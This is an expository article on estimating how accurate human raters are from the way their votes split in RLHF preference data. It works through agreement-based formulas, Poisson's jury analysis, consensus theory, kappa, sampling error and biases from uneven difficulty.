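# Estimating annotator accuracy from the way votes split in human preference data

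## What rater accuracy means when there is no answer key

Human preference data are records of people choosing between responses written by a language model. Developers train models on these choices so that later responses resemble the ones people picked, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who choose are called raters, though papers also call them annotators or labelers. Raters make mistakes, such as skimming, misreading their instructions, or missing a false claim in a fluent paragraph. Developers have reason to ask how often this happens, but most prompts have no answer key to check the choices against.

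When several raters judge the same responses, the way their votes split can partly substitute for an answer key. Under certain assumptions, the splits yield an estimate of how often the average rater is right. Calculating that estimate first requires a definition of "right", which has at least three possible meanings.

### How a choice becomes a reward

Each data point is a comparison in which a rater sees one prompt with two or more candidate responses and picks the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response reads "Jacob Zuma", and the other, which the rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. This comparison can be judged against a checkable fact, unlike a comparison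 between two bedtime stories or two pieces of advice about a quarrel.

Developers ask raters to choose between answers because choosing is easier than writing. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert points out that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. Lambert also warns that the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives, not correct in any absolute sense. A rater who picks the least bad of four bad answers has therefore picked correctly.

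The choices then serve to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number, the reward r, for a given prompt and response. To connect rewards with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For two candidates A and B with rewards r_A and r_B,

P(rater picks A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

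When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being picked. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the model means searching for the parameters that make the recorded picks as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). As Liu and colleagues stress, only the gaps between rewards matter. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

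With more than two candidates the formula extends in the obvious way. For K candidates with rewards r_1 to r_K,

P(rater picks candidate j) = exp(r_j) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K)).

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fitted their reward model this way to raters' picks of the best of four candidates. They used four to get more out of each prompt a rater had to read. If the four candidates had rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, they would get about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7% of the votes. With K = 2, the formula is Bradley-Terry again. The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to cases where raters rank all the candidates. It treats the ranking as a series of picks, first the best of all, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate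 reward model, allows for either pairwise choices or full rankings.

Splitting rankings into pairs can make a dataset seem to hold more opinions than it does, because all the pairs from one ranking reflect one person's opinion. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses and split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses produced 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset.

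These formulas describe which responses raters choose, and none of them contains a term for whether a choice was correct. Even a reward model that predicts the next vote as well as possible will score the worse response higher wherever most raters prefer it.

### One vote or several

Most comparisons get a single vote because votes are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as a smaller one. On a fixed budget, a developer can buy one vote on each of 50,000 comparisons or five votes on each of 10,000, and most choose to cover more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues write that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons". Single votes are so common that the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025), which used a dataset with four votes per comparison, kept one of the four at random to imitate typical training data.

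Some developers do pay several raters to judge the same item, for different reasons. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five raters each to see how well raters agreed. To study how preferences vary between people, Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected picks from at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts, with four candidate responses per prompt, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Two well-known earlier datasets in their comparison, PRISM and Anthropic's HH, have one rater per prompt. Multiple votes can also be used directly in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes on a comparison into a "soft" label, so three votes against one count as 0.75 instead of as a clean win.

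Such a comparison produces a vote split. If five raters see four candidates and three pick the first, one the second and one the third, the split is 3-1-1-0. This records how many raters picked each candidate, but not why, and often not who they were, since some datasets omit rater identities. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tried to study differences between groups of raters on four public datasets but had to drop two. In PRISM, no two raters saw the same conversation, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 was released with averaged scores and no rater identities.

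Published votes may also agree more than the votes raters originally cast. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's successor dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent votes per comparison on a six-step scale from "much better" to "much worse". They then kept only the three votes that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if those three lay more than two steps apart. Agreement among the remaining votes was very high, at 0.89 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. An estimate of rater accuracy based on those votes would therefore reflect the filtering as well as the raters.

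### Agreement without accuracy

High agreement between raters is compatible with any level of accuracy. Suppose two raters each see four candidates per comparison and both always pick the longest. They agree every time, but if the longest candidate is the best in 40% of comparisons, each rater is right 40% of the time. A third rater with the same habit would add no information. Two raters who always picked the best candidate would have the same record of unanimous votes.

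Agreement between raters sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, but no matching lower limit. When two raters pick different candidates, at most one of them can have picked the best. If they agree on a fraction a of comparisons, their average accuracy can therefore be at most (1 + a)/2. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. By this formula, those raters' average accuracy was at most about 86%, if every comparison has one best answer. The upper limit holds regardless of how the raters err.

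Raters share shortcuts in real data too, though the length example exaggerates them. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize articles and found that it mostly copied whole sentences. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people. The team suspected that some raters had checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and conceded that what raters had judged did not match the quality the team wanted.

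Expertise does not guarantee accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 choices by clinicians between pairs of medical answers. The clinicians also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness, which let the researchers compare each pick with that clinician's own scores. Surface features such as response length explained slightly more of the variation in the picks than accuracy and harmlessness did. The surface features also included ratings of clarity and completeness where the clinicians had given them, and those are arguably part of quality, so the result does not show that clinicians simply rewarded length. It does show that a clinician's pick does not always match the same clinician's judgment of safety.

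Researchers can occasionally build an answer key. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted one language model to produce legal work at three levels of quality and asked practicing lawyers to choose between pairs. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is about as close to a direct measurement of accuracy as open-ended work allows, but some of the mismatches may be errors in the key, because a prompt for weaker work does not always produce weaker work. Yang and colleagues also warn that raters can agree closely because they rely on the same surface cues.

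### Three standards of "right"

Accuracy has to be measured against a standard, and the same votes can score very differently under different standards. In an invented example, a user asks about combining two medicines. Candidate A is warm and clear but gets a dose wrong, B is dry and correct, C is brief and vague, and D is off topic. The instructions tell raters to put factual accuracy first. Of five raters, three choose A, one chooses B, one chooses C, and none choose D.

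By the instructions, B is the best candidate, so one of the five raters is right and accuracy is 20%. If the aim was to find out which response most users would favor, and most would favor A, then three of the five are right and accuracy is 60%. If the aim was for each rater to report a personal preference, and all five would keep their picks after a second reading, accuracy is 100%.

Most developers judge raters by the criterion in the instructions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes two roles that fit this standard: raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, or they may supply evidence about a matter of fact. In both roles, whether a rater is right depends on something outside the rater. The criterion can change, however. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness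 and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. When a request invites a harmful answer, the best candidate under one set of instructions could be the worst under the other.

If the standard is the majority view of a population, a rater in the minority can report an honest opinion and still count as wrong. When raters are a random sample of that population and vote honestly, their accuracy on a comparison is the share of people who hold the most common view, which makes "accuracy" an odd word for it. The population also has to be specified, because groups can disagree. In MultiPref, the four-vote dataset behind the *ResponseRank* experiments, two votes come from crowdworkers and two from people with relevant expertise. Jha found that in the 2,885 comparisons where the two raters in each group agreed, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

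The groups may well differ, but that figure is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because it rests on only two votes from each group per comparison. If there were no ties and the experts and crowd were identical, with 80% of each favoring the same response on every comparison, chance alone would produce opposite winners in about 11% of the comparisons where both groups were unanimous.

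The last standard is the rater's considered preference, meaning what they would choose with enough time and attention. An error here is a slip, such as a hasty click or a choice swayed by which response came first. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the signs of a genuine preference, such as giving the same answer at a later date and under a different wording. They argue that many votes lack these signs because people asked about something they have never considered will often make up an answer on the spot. In those cases there may be no preference for the vote to match, which would leave accuracy undefined. Even raters with firm preferences can be judging different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their reading consistently.

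Coyne concludes that agreement is a sensible check when raters aim at a common target, whether the designers' wishes or the facts. It is not a sensible check when raters are there to represent a range of opinion, since a representative sample of a divided public should disagree. Nor is it when raters have the authority to decide the matter themselves, as a legislature does, because then there is no prior answer for them to get wrong. Coyne also observes that instructions rarely make clear which role raters have. A rater told to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may follow company policy, personal judgment or a guess at what the public thinks, and one dataset can easily contain all three.

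### The quantities and the problem

The calculations in later sections use four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | the number of candidates in a comparison |
| m | the number of raters who vote on it |
| p | accuracy: the probability that a rater picks the best candidate by the stated standard |
| a | agreement rate: the probability that two different raters pick the same candidate in the same comparison |

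The agreement rate a is the fraction of voter pairs that agree, averaged over many comparisons. Five voters form ten pairs, and in a 3-1-1-0 split only the three pairs within the majority agree, so that comparison contributes 3/10. If raters picked at random among K candidates, their accuracy p and agreement rate a would both be 1/K, or 25% with four candidates.

The calculations also assume that every comparison has exactly one best candidate, the same for all raters. This can hold if "best" is defined by the instructions or by the majority view of a named population. If it is defined by raters' considered preferences, the assumption holds only where raters want the same thing, and people differ in taste. Under any of these standards, the assumption is harder to defend when candidates are nearly tied. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their queries had no unambiguous ground truth, especially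 when two outputs were similar.

No one can tell from the votes alone which standard the raters were following. In the medicine example, the split would be 3-1-1-0 whether the three raters in the majority had misjudged the facts or had correctly reported what they liked. To find out, someone has to read the instructions, question raters or check a sample against answers from a more trusted source.

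We want to estimate the average p, but we never observe which candidate was best. We observe K, m and the splits, and we can compute a from the splits.

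## Turning agreement between raters into an accuracy figure

Six assumptions are enough to convert the agreement rate a into an accuracy p:

- Every comparison has exactly one best candidate, and it is the same for all raters.
- Errors are independent. Once the best candidate is fixed, one rater's choice tells nothing about another's.
- Errors are uniform. A rater who errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong candidates.
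- Comparisons are equally difficult, so accuracy is the same on all of them.
- Raters are equally accurate.
- Accuracy is above chance, so p is greater than 1/K.

Real preference data violate most of these assumptions to some degree. Independence is especially likely to fail, because raters who never speak to each other can still fall into the same habit, which inflates the accuracy estimate. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes a case from the company's work for Ziegler and colleagues, in which raters had to pick the most descriptive of four continuations of a story. The most descriptive continuation was usually also the longest, so a rater who always picked the longest could pass the company's quality checks and earn more per hour than an honest one. Scale AI noticed when its quality audit results dipped and the average time per task began to fall, and it added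 check questions on which the longest option was wrong.

Differences in accuracy between raters do much less harm, at least when the goal is to estimate average accuracy. Suppose that each comparison has four candidates, that half of a large pool of raters are right 85% of the time and the other half 55%, and that raters are assigned to comparisons at random. Two raters then agree 52% of the time, exactly as often as they would if everyone were right 70% of the time, which is the pool's average.

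### The calculation

Two raters can agree in two ways. Both may pick the best candidate, which happens with probability p × p = p². Or both may pick the same wrong candidate. A rater errs with probability 1 − p and spreads the errors evenly over K − 1 wrong candidates, so each wrong candidate gets picked with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). Both raters land on a particular wrong candidate with the square of that probability, and there are K − 1 wrong candidates on which they could meet. Adding everything up,

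a = p² + (1 − p)²/(K − 1).

With four candidates and an accuracy of 70%, for example, a = 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52.

The equation is easier to solve after rescaling both quantities so that random choice scores 0 and perfection scores 1. For agreement, the rescaled version is chance-corrected agreement, S = (a − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K). For accuracy it is competence, q = (Kp − 1)/(K − 1). Substituting p = 1/K + (1 − 1/K)q into the equation for a makes the terms with a single q cancel, which leaves

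a = 1/K + (1 − 1/K)q², and therefore S = q².

Chance-corrected agreement is the square of competence. Taking the square root and undoing the rescaling gives the estimate:

p = 1/K + (1 − 1/K)√S.

In the example, S = (0.52 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and p = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, which matches the true accuracy.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling on accuracy without assuming uniform errors. Two raters are both right with probability p², so agreement is at least p² and p is at most √a. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a version of this for raters who differ in accuracy. It requires only that one rater's being right never makes another less likely to be right, and raters who share bad habits will usually meet this condition too. The average agreement in the theorem includes each rater paired with themselves, which makes little difference in a large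 pool. When a is 0.52, this ceiling is 0.72, a little tighter than the ceiling of (1 + a)/2 = 0.76 that holds however raters err. The estimate of 0.70 is just below both.

### The second root

A square root can be positive or negative. S = 0.36 fits a competence of 0.6, but it equally fits −0.6, which stands for raters who do worse than chance. The corresponding accuracy is

p = 1/K − (1 − 1/K)√S.

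With two candidates, this second solution always exists and equals one minus the first. Raters who are right 84% of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 16% of the time. Accidentally swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" columns of a dataset would therefore leave its agreement rate unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward during one training run. The model learned to produce the worst output it could, and because the researchers were asleep, nobody noticed until training had finished.

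With more candidates, the second solution is often negative and therefore impossible. In the four-candidate example it would be 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20. If errors are uniform, raters who are never right agree 1/(K − 1) of the time, so an agreement rate above that level leaves only the positive solution. The threshold is one half for three candidates and one third for four. Below it, both solutions are possible. If raters choosing among four candidates agree 30% of the time, they could be right in 44% of comparisons or in 6%.

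The votes fit accuracies of 84% and 16% equally well, so choosing 84% requires assuming that raters do better than chance. This assumption is usually safe, because raters would do consistently worse than chance only if they recognized the best candidate and avoided it, or if they misunderstood the question in the same way. A dozen comparisons with known answers would normally be enough to show which accuracy is right.

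### Poisson's jurors

The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson found the same two roots in 1837, when he tried to work out how often a French juror voted correctly. He had no answer key, since even a confession, he pointed out in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases*, does not make guilt certain. But the government had begun to publish court statistics, which included some information about how juries split.

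A jury had twelve members, and from 1825 to 1830 seven votes were enough to convict. Over those six years juries convicted 25,777 of 42,300 accused, or 60.94%. Poisson also needed the share convicted by seven votes to five, which the records did not give directly. In 1831 a new law required eight votes, and the conviction rate dropped to 53.88%. Poisson took the difference, 7.06% of the accused, as the share whom juries had previously convicted by seven to five. Records of judges' interventions also supported this estimate. Under the old law, judges had to step in whenever a jury convicted by seven to five, and between 1826 and 1830 they did so in 1,911 of 26,883 cases, or 7.11%.

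That left two observed numbers and two unknowns: u, the probability that a juror votes correctly, and k, the probability before the trial that the accused is guilty. If jurors err independently, the probability of a conviction by exactly seven to five is

792 × [k u⁷(1 − u)⁵ + (1 − k) u⁵(1 − u)⁷],

where 792 is the number of ways to choose the five dissenters. The first term covers guilty defendants, for whom seven jurors are right, and the second covers innocent ones, for whom seven are wrong. A similar sum gives the overall conviction rate. Solving both equations by trial and error, Poisson found u = 0.749 and k = 0.639, so a juror was right about three times in four.

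The estimate of juror accuracy depends largely on how many convictions were narrow. If jurors had tossed coins, they would have convicted 19% of defendants by seven to five. If they had been right 90% of the time, with the same k, the figure would have been about 0.2%. The actual figure was 7%. Poisson also solved the equations separately for crimes against persons and crimes against property, and got 0.679 and 0.777 respectively.

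The equations fit just as well with u and k replaced by 1 − u and 1 − k. Solomon (1983), in *Jury Size and Jury Verdicts*, restates the model in modern notation and gives the mirror solution, in which 36% of the accused are guilty and jurors are right a quarter of the time. Poisson rejected this solution by requiring both numbers to exceed one half, but made an exception for the political trials of the French Revolution. He thought that in those years the accused might have been more likely to be innocent than guilty, and jurors might have deliberately voted wrongly more often than not.

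"Right" had a special meaning in this work. Poisson used "guilty" to mean "convictable": the citizens who could be called as jurors would consider the evidence of guilt strong enough to justify conviction. This standard is close to the majority view of a named population, which is one of the standards available for preference data. The estimate of 75% therefore does not measure how often jurors were right about who had committed the crime.

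Later in 1837 Poisson reversed the calculation in a short paper, *Note sur la proportion des condamnations prononcées par les jurys*. Subtracting the 7.11% from the old conviction rate gives 53.82%, almost exactly the 53.88% that juries produced under the new law. This match confirms only that jurors' voting habits were stable from one year to the next, since jurors who shared the same prejudices every year would have produced an equally good match. Oscar Sheynin, who translated the book into English, remarks that Poisson never mentioned that one juror's decision might depend on another's. It very likely did, because all twelve had listened to the same witnesses.

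### The same relation in anthropology

Romney, Weller and Batchelder derived the square-root relation for multiple-choice questions in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). They wanted to help anthropologists who interview members of a culture without knowing the right answers to their own questions. In their model, an informant knows the answer with probability D and otherwise guesses at random among L options, so the informant is right with probability D + (1 − D)/L. This is the formula that links accuracy to competence, with L in place of K and D in place of q.

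Two informants i and j match if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess the same option. Adding the cases together,

P(match) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L.

The match rate of two people, corrected for guessing, is the product of their competences. If the two are equally competent, this gives S = q² again. The product form also lets competence differ from person to person, and Romney and colleagues used it to give each informant a separate score.

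They make familiar assumptions: there is a common truth, answers are independent once that truth is fixed, questions are equally difficult, people who guess favor no option, and nobody's competence is negative.

The model did fairly well on a test for which the researchers had an answer key. They gave 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions to 41 students in a student union. Using only the matches between students, they estimated an average competence of 0.54, compared with 0.49 from the key. These figures correspond to accuracies of 77% and 74.5%. The students' individual scores from the two methods correlated at 0.93. The small overestimate may come partly from errors that many students shared, such as the belief, held by most of them, that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

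In field data from Guatemala, informants agreed closely on which of 27 diseases were contagious, and the model fitted their answers. It did not fit at all when they were asked which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicine, and Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no shared set of beliefs about this. The average correlation between two informants' answers on the hot-cold question was only 0.13. For true-or-false questions, this correlation is roughly the square of competence, so someone who took the square root without checking the fit would have got a competence of 0.36 and an accuracy of 68%, even though there was no common set of answers to measure accuracy against.

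Romney and colleagues say that their method is for shared knowledge and that "preference" data need other models. This limit matters for preferences between chatbot responses. If the instructions set a criterion that all raters try to apply, the data resemble answers to the general knowledge test. If raters report what they like, the data may be closer to the answers about hot and cold medicines.

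### Why kappa is not an accuracy

The form of chance-corrected agreement used here, known as Bennett's S, is older than the consensus model. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed it in 1954. It treats all K options as equally likely to be picked by chance, so chance agreement is always 1/K.

Papers on human feedback more often report a version of kappa. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines Cohen's kappa for two raters as (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). This is the same form as S, but kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category. Fleiss' kappa does the same for larger groups. When raters pick the best of K candidates shown in random order, the categories are screen positions, so raters use each about equally often and kappa is nearly equal to S.

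S and kappa differ when the categories have meanings and one is much more common. Suppose that 90% of a set of responses are harmless, and that two raters each label 90% of responses correctly, with independent errors that are equally frequent on harmless and harmful responses. They agree 82% of the time, so S is 0.64, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 90%. But each rater uses the label "harmless" 82% of the time, so the chance agreement used to calculate kappa is 70%, and kappa is only 0.39. If half the responses were harmful, raters with the same accuracy would get a kappa of 0.64.

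Even where kappa equals S, it is not an accuracy, because it corresponds to the square of competence. According to the *Guide*, people generally consider agreement above 0.6 acceptable. Under the six assumptions, an S of 0.6 means an accuracy of 89% with two candidates and 83% with four, rather than 60%.

### Best-of-four votes from 2019

Ziegler and colleagues published one of the earliest sets of agreement rates for language model feedback, and it suits the formula well because each rater picked the best of four candidates. In the sentiment task, the candidates were continuations of a book passage, and raters had to choose "the most positive and happy" one. In the TL;DR task, the candidates were summaries of Reddit posts.

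To judge the quality of the data afterwards, the team took 100 of the queries that five raters had answered, using only text from the model before any training on feedback. Two of the paper's authors then voted on each query. An appendix gives the rates at which people picked the same candidate. Ziegler and colleagues did not convert these rates into accuracies, so the last two columns below are new calculations from their figures.

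| Who is compared | Task | Agreement | S | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters | Sentiment | 38 ± 2% | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Two raters | TL;DR | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Two authors | Sentiment | 62 ± 5% | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Two authors | TL;DR | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Raters who agree only 38% of the time may still find the best of four candidates more than half the time. All four agreement rates are above one third, so the second root is impossible in every row.

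The researchers wrote the instructions and presumably took care, yet the formula still estimates that they were wrong on more than a fifth of the queries. Some of those answers may not be mistakes, because a query has no single best candidate when the top ones are nearly tied. Anyone choosing between flawed summaries also had to weigh accuracy against coverage and grammar, which, according to the paper, makes it hard even for honest people to be consistent. The formula counts all such disagreement as inaccuracy.

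The raters' votes and the authors' votes may also have clustered around different candidates. The calculation does not rule this out, because it measures each group's accuracy relative to whichever candidate that group's votes cluster around. The appendix reports that an author and a rater agreed 44 ± 5% of the time for sentiment and 38 ± 5% for TL;DR, and these figures make it possible to test for shared errors.

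The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which the authors agreed with Scale AI's raters, but its appendix gives them as the rates at which pairs of raters agreed with each other. If the main text were correct, each figure would reflect the product of an author's competence and a rater's, as in the consensus model. Dividing by the authors' competence would put the raters' accuracy at about 0.44 for sentiment and 0.55 for TL;DR, roughly ten points lower than in the table. The appendix is probably more reliable, since it lists all three kinds of pair separately and gives an error margin for each.

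### Two-way agreement in InstructGPT

Most preference data consist of choices between two responses. With K = 2 there is only one wrong candidate, so the assumption that errors are uniform always holds. The formula becomes p = ½ + ½√(2a − 1).

For the InstructGPT raters, whose agreement rate was 72.6 ± 1.5%, S is 0.45 and the estimated accuracy is 0.84. A second group of raters, who contributed nothing to the training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, which gives 0.87. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73 ± 4% between researchers in an earlier summarization project, which gives 0.84. They do not report any of these accuracies themselves.

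Oddly, the first group, which had passed a screening test, ranked below the second, which came from the same vendors but had not been screened. We cannot tell from agreement rates whether the unscreened raters really were better, judged easier comparisons, or relied more on the same surface cues.

Raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the main text does not explain whether the 72.6% counts two raters as agreeing when they order a pair of responses the same way or when they put the same response first. This makes little difference to the estimate, which would be 0.84 for pairs and 0.85 for the top choice among either four or nine responses.

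Ties could matter more, and the main text does not explain how the team counted them. Suppose one rater called a tie and the other did not in 10% of cases, and the team scored these as disagreements. The raters would then have agreed in 81% of the remaining cases, which would raise the accuracy estimate to 0.89. Anyone who applies the formula to a published agreement rate should first check how ties were counted.

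### Sampling error

An agreement rate from a limited number of comparisons is partly luck, and the square root passes that luck on to p. A small change in a changes p by 1/(2√S) times as much, because the factors that contain K cancel. If SE stands for standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, then

SE(p) = SE(a)/(2√S).

The margins in the 2019 table appear to be standard errors. Each of the 100 queries had one pair of authors, and 100 yes-or-no outcomes with a 62% success rate have a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/100) = 4.9 points, which matches the published ±5. Converted to accuracy, the margins are about 2 points for the raters and 4 for the authors. The authors lead the raters by 21 points on sentiment (about five standard errors) and by 12 points on TL;DR (about three). Chance in the selection of queries is therefore unlikely to explain either gap.

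The denominator contains √S, the raters' competence, so the error grows as their accuracy approaches chance. The table below assumes four candidates and a standard error of 2 points on agreement.

| True accuracy | Agreement rate | Standard error of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

This happens because agreement barely changes when accuracy is near chance. Raising accuracy from 25% to 30% raises agreement by only a third of a point, so a tiny fluctuation in agreement produces a large change in estimated accuracy. In the last row, the standard error formula is no longer reliable, and it is better to convert both ends of a range for a into accuracies. Two standard errors either side of the true agreement rate gives a range of 21% to 29%. The upper end corresponds to an accuracy of 43%, while the lower end is below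 chance agreement, where S is negative and has no real square root. Such data are compatible with any accuracy from pure guessing to 43%.

When more than two people vote on each comparison, calculating SE(a) has to account for the overlap between pairs of votes. A hundred comparisons with five votes each contain a thousand pairs, but the ten pairs within a comparison come from the same five votes. If one rater in a unanimous comparison had voted differently, four pairs would change from agreement to disagreement. For raters like those in the sentiment task, treating the thousand pairs as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Under the six assumptions, the correct figure is 2.2 points, the same as for about 480 independent pairs.

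The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which here means resampling whole comparisons. Each round draws 100 comparisons at random from a dataset of 100, keeping all the votes on each one together. The draws are made with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. Each round then recalculates a and p, and the spread of p over a thousand or more rounds estimates its standard error. If the same few raters voted on everything, the comparisons are not independent either, and the resampling should draw raters at random as well.

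Collecting more votes per comparison reduces the total number of votes needed to estimate p, even though the pairs overlap. With sentiment-like raters, a standard error of 1 point on p takes about 3,400 comparisons with two votes each (6,800 votes), or about 710 comparisons with five votes each (3,550 votes).

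## Allowing for hard comparisons and tempting wrong answers

Collecting more votes reduces sampling error but does not correct the error caused by a false assumption. Two of the six assumptions are almost certainly false for preference data: that all comparisons are equally hard, and that raters who err are equally likely to pick any of the wrong candidates. Both assumptions make the accuracy estimate too high.

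For now, we still assume that two raters who vote on the same comparison choose independently of each other. Each comparison has its own set of probabilities, one for each candidate, and both raters choose according to those probabilities.

### Uneven difficulty

In an invented dataset with two candidates per comparison, raters are right 95% of the time on half of the comparisons and 55% of the time on the other half, so their average accuracy is 75%. Two raters agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 on the easy comparisons and 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 on the hard ones, so the agreement rate for the whole dataset is 0.705. From this rate, the basic formula gives an accuracy of 82%, seven percentage points too high.

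The trouble comes from averaging squares. Within a single comparison, chance-corrected agreement is the square of competence, as before. Over a whole dataset, S is therefore the average of q², and the formula takes the square root of that average. Jensen's inequality, applied to squares, states that the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The difference between them is the variance:

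average of q² = (average q)² + variance of q.

In the example, competence is 0.9 on the easy comparisons and 0.1 on the hard ones. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so S is 0.41 instead of 0.25, and its square root is 0.64 instead of 0.5. The square root of S overestimates average competence unless the variance is zero.

Real comparisons do differ in difficulty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports how often researchers agreed with each other on which of two summaries was better. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled with high randomness from one model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. (They agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons, but votes cast after a discussion are not independent, so the formula does not apply to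 them.)

Agreement rates of 65% and 80%, converted separately, give accuracies of 0.77 and 0.89. If the two types of comparison were equally common, the average accuracy would be 0.831, while the pooled agreement rate of 72.5% would give 0.835. The difference between the two types therefore causes a bias of less than half a percentage point. But comparisons of the same type also vary in difficulty, which adds to the bias and can't be seen from the two agreement rates.

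When the types are known, it is sensible to apply the formula to each type separately and average the results. In the invented dataset, this would recover 0.95 and 0.55 exactly. The types must come from something other than the votes, such as which models wrote the candidates, because raters sometimes agree or disagree by chance, and sorting comparisons by agreement would mistake that chance for a difference in difficulty.

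*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It fits 18 statistical models to two sets of yes-or-no judgments. In one, five dentists looked for early tooth decay in roughly 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 online workers each judged some of about 3,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second. Han and colleagues then simulated new votes from each fitted model and compared them with the real ones.

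The Dawid-Skene model, a standard model from 1979, lets raters differ in accuracy but treats all items as equally difficult. Its simulated votes had too many middling splits and too little agreement on both datasets. Models with a difficulty term for each item came closer. Some of them reproduced the distribution of votes well on the X-rays, but none of the 18 did so convincingly on the sentence pairs. In most of these models, the difficulty term can push accuracy below one half, so a "difficult" item may mislead most raters rather than leave them guessing.

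### Errors that gather on one candidate

Now suppose that all comparisons are equally difficult but one wrong candidate is tempting. Raters choose among four candidates with probabilities 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first candidate is the best. Two raters agree with probability

0.50² + 0.40² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.415.

The basic formula gives an accuracy of 0.60 from this agreement rate, although the true accuracy is 0.50. If the same raters had spread their errors evenly, they would have agreed only 33% of the time, and the formula would have been correct. The extra agreement comes from raters who both choose the second candidate, and it raises the formula's estimate.

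This also follows from Jensen's inequality. For a given total probability of error, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the wrong candidates are equally popular, so any other split of the errors produces more agreement. In the worst case, all the errors fall on one candidate. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 give an agreement rate of 0.50 and an estimated accuracy of 0.68, although the true accuracy is 0.50. This problem cannot arise with two candidates, because only one of them is wrong.

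Han and colleagues distinguish "focused" confusion, such as mistaking one dog breed for a similar one, from "diffuse" confusion, which occurs when a picture is too unclear to show anything. Focused confusion is probably common in preference data. One response may be nearly as good as the best, or have a flaw that is easy to miss, while another is so bad that hardly anyone picks it.

The sentiment task from 2019 had a rule that could produce such lopsided choices. Ziegler and colleagues told raters never to choose a continuation with sexually explicit or offensive content, however positive it was. When one of the four continuations broke this rule, a rater who had read the instructions was choosing among three. If this had happened in every query, the right value of K would have been 3, and an agreement rate of 38% would have meant an accuracy of 0.51 instead of 0.56. We don't know how often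 it happened, so this only indicates how sensitive the estimate is to K.

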